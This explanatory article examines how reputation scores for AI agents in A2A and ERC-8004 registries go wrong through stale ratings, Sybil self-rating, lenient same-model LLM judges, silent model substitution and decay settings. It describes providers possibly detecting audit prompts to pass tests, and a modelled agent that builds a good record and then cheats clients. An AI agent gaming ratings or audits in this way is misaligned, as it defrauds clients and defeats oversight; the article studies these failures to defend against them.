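# Stale, self-reported and self-evaluated evidence in reputation systems for AI agents

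## What is a machine-to-machine reputation system, and what counts as evidence in it?

A machine-to-machine reputation system is software that records how other software has behaved, computes scores from those records, and gives the scores to programs choosing which other programs to use. The idea comes from online marketplaces such as eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale and strangers check the ratings before trading with them. In the machine version, the parties are agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks and can hire or call other software. They are usually built on a language model. A trip-planning agent might hand the route to one outside agent and the currency conversion to another, both belonging to companies its owner has never dealt with.

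One agent can see very little of another. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 so that agents could delegate work to each other, the delegating agent receives a description of the other agent, a task ID and updates on the task's state. It does not get access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, according to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026). It therefore needs some other basis for choosing an agent, and past behaviour is the obvious one. But a reliable agent can rank below a worse one because its ratings are old, because the worse agent's operator wrote that agent's ratings, or because a system closely related to the worse agent graded its work.

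### The cycle of looking up and rating

The relying agent is the agent that hires another to do a task. It starts at a registry, a shared directory that lists agents and may store feedback about them. It looks up a score for each candidate, picks one, sends the task and examines the result. Then it files a rating, a recorded judgement of one agent with a value, a source and a time. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for a registry now in operation, where one client's feedback may inform the next client's selection. Each choice therefore affects the evidence available for later ones, because only the agent that is picked gets a new rating, while the existing ratings of the others keep ageing.

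The relying agent often cannot tell who deserves the credit for a result. *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) simulates this problem. Agents had to report the values of several features of an environment, each either 0 or 1, and could ask other agents what they had seen. Each agent then learned only what fraction of its whole report was right, and it credited every informant whose value it had adopted with that fraction of a success. If four features out of five were right, the informant behind the one wrong value still earned 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure, while an informant whose correct value the agent had rejected earned 0.2 of a success and 0.8 of a failure. Over many rounds the simulated reputations did track the agents' real abilities, but a single rating of this kind may have little to do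 with the agent being rated.

A reputation score can also determine how closely an agent is supervised. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would let agents with high reputations operate with minimal intervention and would impose caps on transaction values and mandatory oversight on agents with low ones. Under such a rule, an undeserved high score gets the agent the job and also removes some of the supervision that might have exposed the mistake.

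### Identity, claim, rating, score, ranking

Five things in this cycle are easy to confuse. An identity is a lasting name to which records can be attached. It identifies which agent a rating is about, but not how that agent has behaved. A claimed capability is a statement by the agent or its operator about what the agent can do, and it need not be based on any past work. A rating is given after a piece of work, or purports to be. A reputation score is a number that software computes from many ratings, and a ranking lists the candidates for a job in order of their scores.

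Mis-ranking means placing a less reliable agent above a more reliable one for a given task. It requires an error that affects some agents' scores more than others'. If every score in a registry were 0.1 too high, the same agent would still come first. Faults in evidence tend to affect scores unevenly, because agents differ in how old their ratings are and who wrote them.

Reputation is also different from trust. Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability and "trust" for the private threshold that a delegator sets in a given context. Of two relying agents that read the same score of 0.82, one can accept it for translating a menu while the other refuses it for moving money. The uniform error of 0.1 would do harm here, because it would lift weak agents over the second agent's threshold. Klos and La Poutré made much the same distinction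 two decades earlier. They treat reputation as one possible source of trust, alongside an agent's own dealings with the other party, and the agent's decision is guided by its private trust.

### Two designs: agent cards and ERC-8004

A2A lets an agent's operator make claims about the agent in an agent card, a machine-readable file that normally sits at a fixed path on the operator's own web domain. The card gives the agent's name, provider and version, the addresses and formats for reaching it, the authentication method, and a list of skills with descriptions and sample requests. Client agents read the card to determine whether the agent suits a task, according to A2A Project's *Agent Discovery*. Google Cloud's reference documentation describes a skill as a set of actions that the agent is "highly likely to succeed at". The operator makes that estimate and also wants the work, and Ghumare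 remarks that the sample requests are closer to product copy than to documentation.

Operators can sign their cards cryptographically, which lets a reader detect tampering. A signature does not show that the organisation holding the key deserves the work, as the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) explains, or that the card's contents are true. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) compare six grounds on which protocols can base trust. They classify agent cards as "claim", separate from "reputation" (feedback and history) and "proof" (cryptographic evidence that an agent did something). They add that a language model may overstate its competence without intending to deceive, by hallucinating an ability. They would use claims to shortlist agents and then apply a stronger check.

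ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, is meant to supply the stronger checks. Blockchains are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, and nobody can quietly erase their past entries. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By 13 May, more than 170,000 agents were registered across the three chains that Xiong and colleagues studied, though most of those entries were placeholders with no working agent. The design has three parts.

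The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which the owner can transfer, and a link to a registration file. That file serves much the same purpose as an agent card and may link to one. The owner can replace the file without changing the agent's number. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an earlier draft of the standard, states that the protocol can tie a file to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

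The Reputation Registry stores feedback that a client submits as a number, with two optional free-form tags to name what it measures, such as uptime or success rate. A file kept off the chain may add the task, the tool and a proof of payment. The client can later revoke the feedback, which flags the entry without deleting it, and anyone may append a reply. The registry refuses feedback from the agent's own owner or listed operators.

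The Validation Registry records the verdicts of independent checks. A validator might run the job again, verify a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, or use secure hardware to authenticate the code. The resulting verdict is close to an attestation, which is a signed statement by an identifiable party that something happened or was checked. As of May 2026, Xiong and colleagues found no deployment of this registry on the chains they studied, so ratings were accumulating there without the registry that could have been used to test them.

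It is unclear how many of the ratings come from machines. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that feedback comes mostly from externally owned accounts and that interactions between agents are rare. Either a person or a program can control such an account by holding its private key.

### Computing a score

The draft standard offers a plain average of the ratings and leaves anything more elaborate to outside services. A plain average treats one success out of one like a hundred out of a hundred. The Beta score, a common remedy, starts every agent with two quantities, α = 1 and β = 1, and adds each success to α and each failure to β. The estimate of the agent's success rate is then

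μ = α / (α + β)

For u successes and v failures this equals (u + 1) / (u + v + 2), the form that Klos and La Poutré use. An agent with no record gets 0.5. One success out of one gives 2/3, and a hundred out of a hundred gives 0.99.

The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve over success rates from 0 to 1 that is highest at the rate most plausible given the record. α and β set the curve's shape, and μ is its mean. Before any evidence arrives, α = β = 1 and the curve is flat, so every success rate is treated as equally plausible.

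α and β can also decay with age. Each rating then adds a weight smaller than 1, and the weight shrinks as the rating gets older. The half-life is the time after which a rating counts for half its original weight. With a half-life of three days, a rating counts for a half after three days, a quarter after six and a sixteenth after twelve. The opening 1 and 1 stay as they are. Adding up the weights of all the ratings gives the effective evidence n, the amount of evidence left after discounting for age. (Three days is an arbitrary figure here, and the choice matters a good deal.)

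The mean hides how much evidence lies behind it. One success and one failure give μ = 0.5, and so do nine of each, although the second record pins the rate down much better. A cautious relying agent can therefore pull μ towards 0.5 when evidence is thin. Let the confidence be c = n / (n + 3). Then

score = 0.5 + c × (μ − 0.5)

At n = 3 the score covers half the distance from 0.5 to μ, and at n = 27 it covers nine tenths. The 3 is a setting that a more cautious designer could raise. This rule pulls the scores of agents with short records toward 0.5 twice. The starting values of α and β multiply the raw success rate's distance from 0.5 by n / (n + 2), and c then shrinks that distance further.

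### Four agents and a wrong ranking

Suppose a relying agent has four candidates for the same kind of task and scores them by this rule with the three-day half-life. The figures are invented, and they include the true success rates, which the relying agent does not know.

| Agent | True success rate | Good ratings | Age and origin of the ratings | n | μ | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
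| C | 60% | 20 of 20 | today, from accounts its operator controls | 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| D | 75% | 18 of 20 | today, from a judge that shares D's model | 20 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| B | 70% | 7 of 10 | today, from today's clients | 10 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| A | 95% | 38 of 40 | twelve days ago, from clients | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

In A's row, the ratings are twelve days old, which is four half-lives, so each counts for a sixteenth. The 38 successes add 2.375 to α, making 3.375, and the 2 failures add 0.125 to β, making 1.125, so μ is 3.375 / 4.5 = 0.75. The forty ratings now count as 2.5 units of effective evidence, so c is 2.5 / 5.5, or about 0.45. The score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.61.

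So the best agent ranks last and the worst ranks first, even though the relying agent has made no arithmetic mistake. If it chooses the top-ranked agent, 40% of its tasks will fail, compared with 5% if it chose A.

On the day its clients filed those ratings, A scored 0.90, which would have put it a few thousandths ahead of C. No client has reported a failure since, so A lost its place only because its ratings aged. Even forty successes out of forty, at the same age, would leave A slightly below B. Honest sampling is a poor explanation for C's record, because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would produce twenty successes in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts. D ranks above B, which happens to be the correct order, but the gap of 0.19 between their scores is far wider than the true gap of five percentage points. Most of the difference in scores comes from D's lenient judge.

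### When, from whom, and judged by whom

To see what went wrong, we can ask three things about a rating: when someone observed the behaviour, who supplied the record of it, and who judged whether the work was good.

Evidence is stale when it describes a state of the agent that may no longer hold, perhaps because the operator has since swapped the model or a tool has changed. Stale evidence can still be accurate. A is as good as it was twelve days ago, so its old ratings are still right, but a relying agent that has only the ratings cannot know this. The age of evidence should be counted from the date of the work, but a registry's timestamp usually marks when the rating was filed, which can be much later.

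Evidence is self-reported if the rated agent, its operator, or accounts they control made it up, passed it on or chose which parts of it others would see. Such evidence can be true and still mislead, as when an operator forwards only the genuine ratings that flatter its agent. C's twenty ratings come from Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one principal (the person or organisation that controls an agent or account) presents as separate parties. ERC-8004 bars the addresses recorded as an agent's owner or operator from rating it, but a principal can get round this by opening another address. According to the ERC-8004 draft itself, Sybil attacks remain possible, and Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers on all three chains for this kind of behaviour.

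Self-evaluated evidence is scored by the same system that produced it, or by one that shares that system's model, operator or data. D may have done its twenty tasks this morning, for real clients with no connection to its operator. But the results were marked by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, and this judge runs on the same model as D. It is therefore liable to accept the mistakes that D is liable to make. The first draft of the standard *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left room for such arrangements. It gave agents the roles of server, client and validator, and let one agent hold several of them at once without restriction.

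A registry rarely holds the answers to all three questions. In ERC-8004, a relying agent can find the address that filed a rating, but the address does not reveal its principal. The off-chain file, if the client attached one, includes the time of filing. There is no standard field for the person or system that graded the work.

A single rating can be stale, self-reported and self-evaluated. Suppose C's operator ran C on practice tasks in the spring, had C's own model mark the answers, and filed the marks this morning from a new account. A relying agent that discounts by filing date will treat this as a fresh rating from an unfamiliar client and give it full weight. If the agent learns when the tasks were run, it can reduce the rating's weight to almost nothing. But if the operator had run the tasks yesterday, the age discount would leave most of the weight in place, even though C's own model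 still marked the answers and C's own operator still filed the marks.

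## How does an agent's record go out of date?

A registry files ratings under an identifier, such as an agent's number in ERC-8004. The behaviour that clients rate depends on the language model, its prompt, the tools it calls, the data it reads and the operator who runs it. Any of these can change while the identifier stays the same, and the old ratings then describe an earlier version of the agent. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) defines reputation as a belief about an agent's type, meaning roughly its abilities, given its history. In the paper's model, the type can change from one period to the next, while the history comes from earlier periods. Anyone who relies on the history therefore has to assume something about how the type has changed since, and using a plain average of all past ratings amounts to assuming that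 it hasn't.

### What can change behind a name

Many operators rent their model from a provider and reach it through an API, which lets programs send requests and receive replies. The provider can alter or replace the model without announcing it, so even the agent's operator may not know that the agent has changed. Operators also change the agent themselves when they edit a prompt or a tool. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

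A change to an agent's interface can make it fail even though it is as capable as before. Suppose a currency agent that used to return "1.08" now returns "1,08". The rate is right, but a client program that expects a decimal point may read it as 108. The agent's old ratings are then too high for that client, but still correct for a client whose software accepts decimal commas.

Services also shut down. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Four of the 17 services they identified had closed by the time they finished writing. When an agent disappears like this, its ratings stay in the registry unchanged.

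The operator can change too. The owner of an ERC-8004 agent can sell its token, and the buyer gets every rating attached to it. The ledger shows the transfer, so another agent deciding whether to rely on the ratings could ignore those from before the sale. But the ledger would show no transfer if the owner instead handed over the private key to the account that holds the token, or sold the company that controls the account. The same operator may also start to cheat, without changing the software, once a good record has brought in enough business.

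### Overrated and underrated agents

A stale record can overrate or underrate an agent. Suppose agent A's clients reported 38 successes in 40 tasks, and older reports are not discounted. If A's provider switches to a cheaper model and the true success rate falls from 95% to 60%, the record still gives μ = 39/42, or 0.93. After 40 more tasks at the new rate, with about 24 successes and 16 failures, μ would still be 63/82, or 0.77. If a broken tool caused agent B's three failures in ten tasks, and B succeeds 95% of the time now that the operator has repaired it, B's record still gives μ = 0.67.

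A record that underrates an agent stays wrong longer than one that overrates it. Relying agents keep hiring an overrated agent, and each failure makes its record more accurate. They pass over an underrated agent, so nobody files the ratings that would correct its record. Repairing an agent may therefore do little for its rank unless somebody tries it again despite its low score.

Both errors appeared together in an early experiment. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. One task was to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A relying agent that chose between them in June by their March results would have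 picked GPT-4, which was by then 25 percentage points less accurate than GPT-3.5 on this task.

How much GPT-4 declined depends on the questions. Its June version had largely stopped reasoning step by step and called 98.7% of the numbers composite (not prime), so it got nearly all the composite numbers right but only about 2% of the primes. A client that sent only composite numbers would have been very satisfied. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse, so a single outdated rating for "quality" would have been too high for some tasks and too low for others.

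Some disagreement between two tests is random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues also repeated questions to the same version and got conflicting answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. On a second arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between the March and June versions. But OpenAI offered the two versions as separate dated snapshots, so the experiment measures how much versions of a model can differ and is not evidence that anyone changed a model in secret.

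### Changes under an unchanged name

An agent's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of a model that OpenAI served as gpt-5-chat-latest. Another model played a user in a troubled or delusional conversation, and a grader recorded harmful replies, such as encouraging a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back. In August 2025, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour roughly ten to one. In October, on the same 14 opening prompts, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio. The August figures come from an earlier benchmark run, so differences in procedure may explain part of the gap, although an older OpenAI model gave roughly the same results both times. Users can tell from the word "latest" that the provider may point the name at a new version, but ratings filed under that name in August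 would still have applied in October.

To find out how often such changes happen, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) of output. They also asked for the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. Log probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none across 19 OpenAI endpoints.

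These changes are unconfirmed, as two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the provider returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter did. At the observed rate, if agent A ran on one such endpoint, the chance of a flagged change in the twelve days since its ratings would be about 3%. A three-day half-life cuts the record to a sixteenth of its weight over the same period, which is a large discount for that level of risk. The true risk that A has changed would be higher, because its operator may have edited prompts and tools, and those edits do not show up in a provider's log probabilities.

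*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects changes to an LLM endpoint using only the text it returns. The system sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts, converts the replies to numerical vectors, and measures how far they lie from an earlier batch. It then reshuffles the two batches many times to see how large a distance chance alone would produce, and reports a change once enough evidence has built up over successive checks. In controlled trials, it caught a new model family, a new version, new serving software and a lower-precision copy at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight change in the randomness setting.

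Leshin and colleagues found large differences between the live endpoints of companies serving the same model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, the endpoint of the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no change, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that one detected change came from moving to different hardware after a machine failed. These alarms show that outputs have shifted, which may or may not affect how well an agent does its job.

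An agent's behaviour can also change and then change back. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked the model Sonnet 5 a set of questions every day, including when its training data ended. On most days it answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August. Its comments on those six days were also about 16% longer, and it expected political reforms to have smaller effects, though its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. A model's own account of its training data is unreliable, but these changes coincided closely enough to suggest that a different model or configuration was answering. If so, ratings gathered over that month would have combined two agents under one name.

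### Is it the model it claims to be?

A provider may also serve a model other than the one it advertises. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) devised a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. It compares replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether replies differ more between the two sets than within each. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test detected a range of known alterations at a median rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

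Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared replies from 24 resellers' shadow endpoints with a library of known models. Eleven of the endpoints matched a different model from the one being sold. On medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

Ordinary ratings would miss some of these substitutions. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" behaved like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In direct tests, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition mathematics. Clients with tasks like the science questions would have rated both models about the same, and a client who then brought harder mathematics would have relied on a record based on another model's work.

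The checks also make mistakes. In trials with known substitutions, matching against the library missed 5% of them, and the test of Gao and colleagues missed almost 19%. A provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. When 10% of requests are substituted, *API-TAIL* (2026), which uses only the returned text, detects it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flags endpoints with no substitution at most 6.9% of the time. A passed test also covers only the period in which it ran. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) both warn that providers might learn to recognise test questions and send those to the genuine model.

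### When a good record makes cheating pay

Testing an agent's AI model would not reveal that its operator plans to build up a reputation and then exploit it. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) ask when the fear of losing a reputation is enough to prevent this. They model one agent that maximises its profit over an unlimited number of periods. Its reputation has two parts: how good its ratings are and how much evidence supports them. Together these determine v, the volume of business clients entrust to the agent, which is zero if either part is zero.

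In each period the agent chooses between honest work and cheating. Honest work earns a fee f on each unit of v, less the cost of doing the work well. Cheating takes a larger share, θ, of v. Afterwards the agent carries on with a damaged reputation or under a new name, and it may have to pay a re-entry cost k. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much next period's profit counts relative to this period's, and it is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often. Cheating pays if

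θv − k + δW > H

where W is the value of carrying on from the damaged or new position, and H is the value of working honestly now and doing whatever is best afterwards. Reputation deters cheating when it makes H much larger than W. A cheap new name weakens the deterrent by lowering k, and a chance to rebuild quickly weakens it by raising W.

The condition is easiest to work out when each new rating barely moves the reputation. Honest work then brings in about fv every period, with a total value of fv / (1 − δ). If θ is greater than f / (1 − δ), a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, because the amount the agent can steal grows faster with v than the value of its future fees. If θ is smaller, a better reputation strengthens discipline. This comparison gives only the direction, and whether cheating pays at a given v also depends on k and W. With the paper's default values of θ =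 0.7 and f = 0.06, v running from 0 to 1, and new names starting at v = 0.01, the results are:

| δ | Re-entry cost k | Stake | Cheating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | none | when v is above 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | none | never |
| 0.90 | 0 | none | always |
| 0.95 | 0 | none | when v is below 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 10% of v | never |

In the first row, an agent with little business does best by staying honest, and one with a lot of business does best by cheating. A relying agent that looks for a long, good record would then direct its money to the agents with the most reason to steal it. In the fourth row, the small agents cheat because they have little to lose and can start again for free.

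The stake in the last row is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In this example it removes the temptation to cheat, assuming that locking up the money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period. Honest agents also pay this cost, and in the model they put less effort into quality when the stake is larger. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation at high volumes, though in this simplified case it never makes cheating profitable at additional reputation levels. The penalty also requires someone to detect the cheating, which the model assumes will happen.

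Gatta and colleagues also compare a cheat who keeps the old name with one who must start under a new one. Solving the model numerically, they find that cheating is generally profitable at fewer reputation levels when the cheat is forced to restart, because a cheat who keeps the name also keeps the long track record. Simple scores make it easy to keep a good reputation after cheating. One theft added to A's undiscounted record would lower μ from 0.93 to 0.91, however much money A had taken.

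This result is theoretical. Feedback in the model follows quality exactly, with no luck or false ratings, and the default values do not come from market data. The simplified condition also becomes less accurate as each rating counts for more. The model does not cover the sale of names, but its logic suggests that an owner about to leave the market should accept almost any price, since they expect no more fees. A buyer who means to cheat could pay up to nearly θv.

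### New names and honest newcomers

If bad agents can drop their names and return under new ones, registries have a reason to distrust every new agent. Under the scoring rule used for the four agents, an agent with no record scores 0.5. An agent with two successes in ten, all reported today, has μ = 3/12 = 0.25. The allowance for thin evidence (c = 10/13) raises its score to 0.31, still below 0.5, so its operator gains by abandoning the name and registering again. A registry could remove this incentive by ranking new names below every known agent, but then an excellent newcomer would rank below an agent that fails eight times in ten.

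Friedman and Resnick studied this dilemma in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet at random. Either one can gain by exploiting the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both exploit. Anyone can take a new name at any time. Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established members until they have built up a record. The dues discourage players from abandoning a name, much as k does in *Tempting the Agent*. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when players sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation.

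Honest newcomers are therefore distrusted at first because of a problem they did not cause. An entry fee would allow others to trust them from the start, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little. The other remedy Friedman and Resnick discuss is a free name that its holder cannot replace. Some authority would have to make sure that each principal gets only one, even though a principal can run any number of software agents.

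### Tying a record to a version

A reputation system can stop an agent from inheriting ratings it has not earned by attaching every rating to a version of the agent and starting each new version with an empty record. The June version of GPT-4 would not have benefited from the March version's 84%, and B's three failures would no longer have counted against it once its operator had repaired the tool.

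But most of what an update discards may still be true. If A's operator corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt on the day A scored 0.90, A would drop to 0.5 and rank below B and C. An operator that updates every week would never build up much of a record. The operator of a bad agent could also clear its record by releasing a trivial new version under the same name. Operators of good agents would have reason to delay improvements or keep quiet about them.

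A compromise is to keep part of the old record, depending on how much the agent has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring this change by D, the share of requests for which two consecutive versions produce different outcomes. If the outcome is whether the task succeeded, the success rate on the full set of requests cannot have changed by more than D. With D = 0.03, an agent that succeeded 95% of the time must now succeed between 92% and 98% of the time, apart from sampling error. But *RADE*'s own examples of outcomes are broader, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person, and with these D would not count an answer that changed from right to wrong. Measuring D also requires running both versions on the same requests, which an outsider can no longer do once the operator has withdrawn the old one.

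An outsider may be unable to confirm which version of an agent is running. The operator could publish a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) of its prompt and tools, but a client that sees only replies cannot tell whether those files produced them. An operator that rents its model cannot vouch for the model either. Mathematical proofs can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but Chauvin and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a model of 13 billion parameters, and that another, which needs much less computation, requires the provider's cooperation.

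Instead of relying on declared versions, a registry could use observed ones. The system that Leshin and colleagues built divides an endpoint's history into periods in which its outputs stayed stable, and a registry could give full weight only to ratings from the current period. An operator could not then hide a large change or declare a new version when nothing had changed. However, each check takes 800 requests, and an endpoint like DeepInfra's, where nearly every check raised an alarm, would lose its record every few hours, whether or not its work had got worse.

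## How quickly should old evidence lose its weight?

A registry seldom has a record of when an agent changed, but it does have the age of every rating. It can therefore discount ratings by age, assuming that the agent is more likely to have changed since an old rating than since a recent one. Agents that have got worse will keep their old scores if the discount is too gentle, but a discount that is too steep will cost reliable agents scores they still deserve.

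### The cost of forgetting

Suppose that each day removes the same fraction of whatever weight a rating has left. If the weight halves every h days, a rating of age t has weight

w(t) = 2^(−t/h) = e^(−λt), where λ = ln 2 / h

All existing ratings then lose the same fraction of their weight, so the registry can keep only two running totals, one for successes and one for failures, and multiply both by the same number as time passes.

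Now suppose that an agent gets r ratings a day and succeeds with probability p. The weights of its ratings add up to r/λ, or rh / ln 2. This is the effective evidence n, and it stays at that level however long the agent goes on working. The variance of a weighted mean is p(1−p) times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. The squared weights decay twice as fast, so they add up to r/(2λ), and

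variance = p(1−p) × (r/2λ) / (r/λ)² = p(1−p) × ln 2 / (2rh)

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. A longer half-life reduces it but makes the record slower to reflect a change. If ratings keep arriving at the same pace, the ratings from before a change still hold 2^(−t/h) of the total weight t days later. Their share falls to 10% after about 3.3 half-lives. For an agent with four ratings a day and a success rate of 90%, the figures are:

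| Half-life | Effective evidence n | Standard error | Time to replace 90% of the old weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 17 | 0.05 | 10 days |
| 30 days | 173 | 0.016 | 100 days |

With the three-day half-life, chance alone will often reverse the order of two agents whose true success rates differ by five percentage points. The thirty-day half-life cuts the error to about a third, but the registry needs more than three months to replace most of the evidence about an agent that has changed.

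ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) complain in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* that the literature gives no basis for choosing the rate of decay. One earlier proposal tied the rate to the number of observations over which an agent's behaviour stays constant, but included no way to estimate that number.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that an agent's success rate jumps at random moments, q times a day on average, to a new value unrelated to the old one, and that these values have a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error of the weighted success rate is then

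σ² × q / (λ + q) + p(1−p) × λ / (2r)

The first term is the error from ratings that predate a jump, and the second is the error from chance. Their sum is smallest when λ + q = σ × √(2rq / p(1−p)). With σ = 0.15, p(1−p) = 0.09 and four ratings a day, the best half-life is about three days if the agent changes once a month. It is about ten days if the agent changes 0.86 times a year, the rate at which Chauvin and colleagues found suspected changes in model endpoints.

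The best half-life also depends on how often clients rate the agent. An agent that changes monthly but gets only four ratings every ten days needs a half-life of about 14 days, because a shorter one would leave too few ratings to average. A registry that uses one half-life for all agents will therefore discount old ratings too quickly for rarely rated agents, too slowly for frequently rated ones, or both.

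### Agent A after twelve idle days

Agent A succeeded at 38 of 40 tasks, all on one day. It has not changed since then, and nobody has called it. With the three-day half-life, its score falls from 0.90 to 0.86 after three days, 0.79 after six, 0.70 after nine and 0.61 after twelve. The score drops below B's 0.63 after about eleven and a half days.

A's weighted success rate has not changed either. Its record now holds 2.375 successes out of 2.5, which is still 95%, because all its ratings aged equally. The score falls only because the scoring rule pulls records with little evidence toward 0.5. This also raises the scores of bad agents that sit idle. An agent that has just failed twenty out of twenty tasks scores 0.10, but after twelve days without work it scores 0.44.

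Now suppose A's provider had replaced its model with one that succeeds half the time, and A then succeeded in five of ten new calls today. Without discounting, A would have 43 successes in 50 tasks and a score of 0.83, slightly above D's. With discounting, α is 1 + 2.375 + 5 = 8.375 and β is 1 + 0.125 + 5 = 6.125. This gives μ = 0.58 and, with n = 12.5, a score of 0.56, which is much closer to the new model's success rate of 0.5.

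But discounting by age removed that credit before anyone had seen the new model fail. On the morning of the twelfth day, before the ten calls, A scores 0.61 whether or not its provider has replaced the model, because the ratings are equally old in both cases. Changing the half-life would raise or lower both scores equally, so discounting by age cannot distinguish a reliable agent that has been idle from one that has changed.

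Discounting old evidence also favours busy agents over quiet ones, and this advantage doesn't fade with time. With a three-day half-life, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and gets one rating a day settles at a score of about 0.66. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time but gets four ratings a day settles at about 0.69, so it ranks higher.

A registry can at least show whether a middling score comes from failures or from a lack of recent evidence. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) represents reputation as three numbers that add up to 1. For an agent with r discounted successes and s discounted failures, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2) and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). Over the twelve days, belief in A falls from 0.90 to 0.53, disbelief falls from 0.05 to 0.03 and uncertainty rises from 0.05 to 0.44. A relying agent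 could see that A needs another trial, whereas a score of 0.61 alone might lead it to think that A often fails.

### From counting ratings to counting days

The scoring rule comes from a system designed for online trade. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed the Beta score with a "forgetting factor" between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, the newest rating counts in full, the one before it for 0.9, the one before that for 0.81, and so on.

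This discount depends on the order of the ratings, not their dates. Twelve idle days would not have reduced the weight of A's ratings, while forty new ratings in one hour would have nearly erased the previous forty. That makes sense if agents change through use, but it is a poor fit for an agent whose provider may swap its model on any day, regardless of how much the agent is used.

Discounting by order also limits how certain an estimate can become, as ElSalamouny and colleagues proved. With a factor of 0.9, the weights can never add up to more than ten, however long the record. (Their text compares this to eight observations, but the formula they prove gives ten.) A factor of 0.5 makes the estimate very sensitive to the latest outcome. After five successes, the estimated chance of another is about 0.75, and one failure then lowers it to just under 0.5. Without discounting, the same failure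 would lower the estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. They conclude that discounting the past is a mistake if the agent's success rate is constant.

The usual reason for discounting old evidence is that an agent may build up a good record in order to exploit it. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017), a review of ranking methods, describes an early test by Sabater and Sierra in which a simulated user behaved reliably until its reputation was high, then began to commit fraud. Its reputation soon fell because recent ratings carried more weight.

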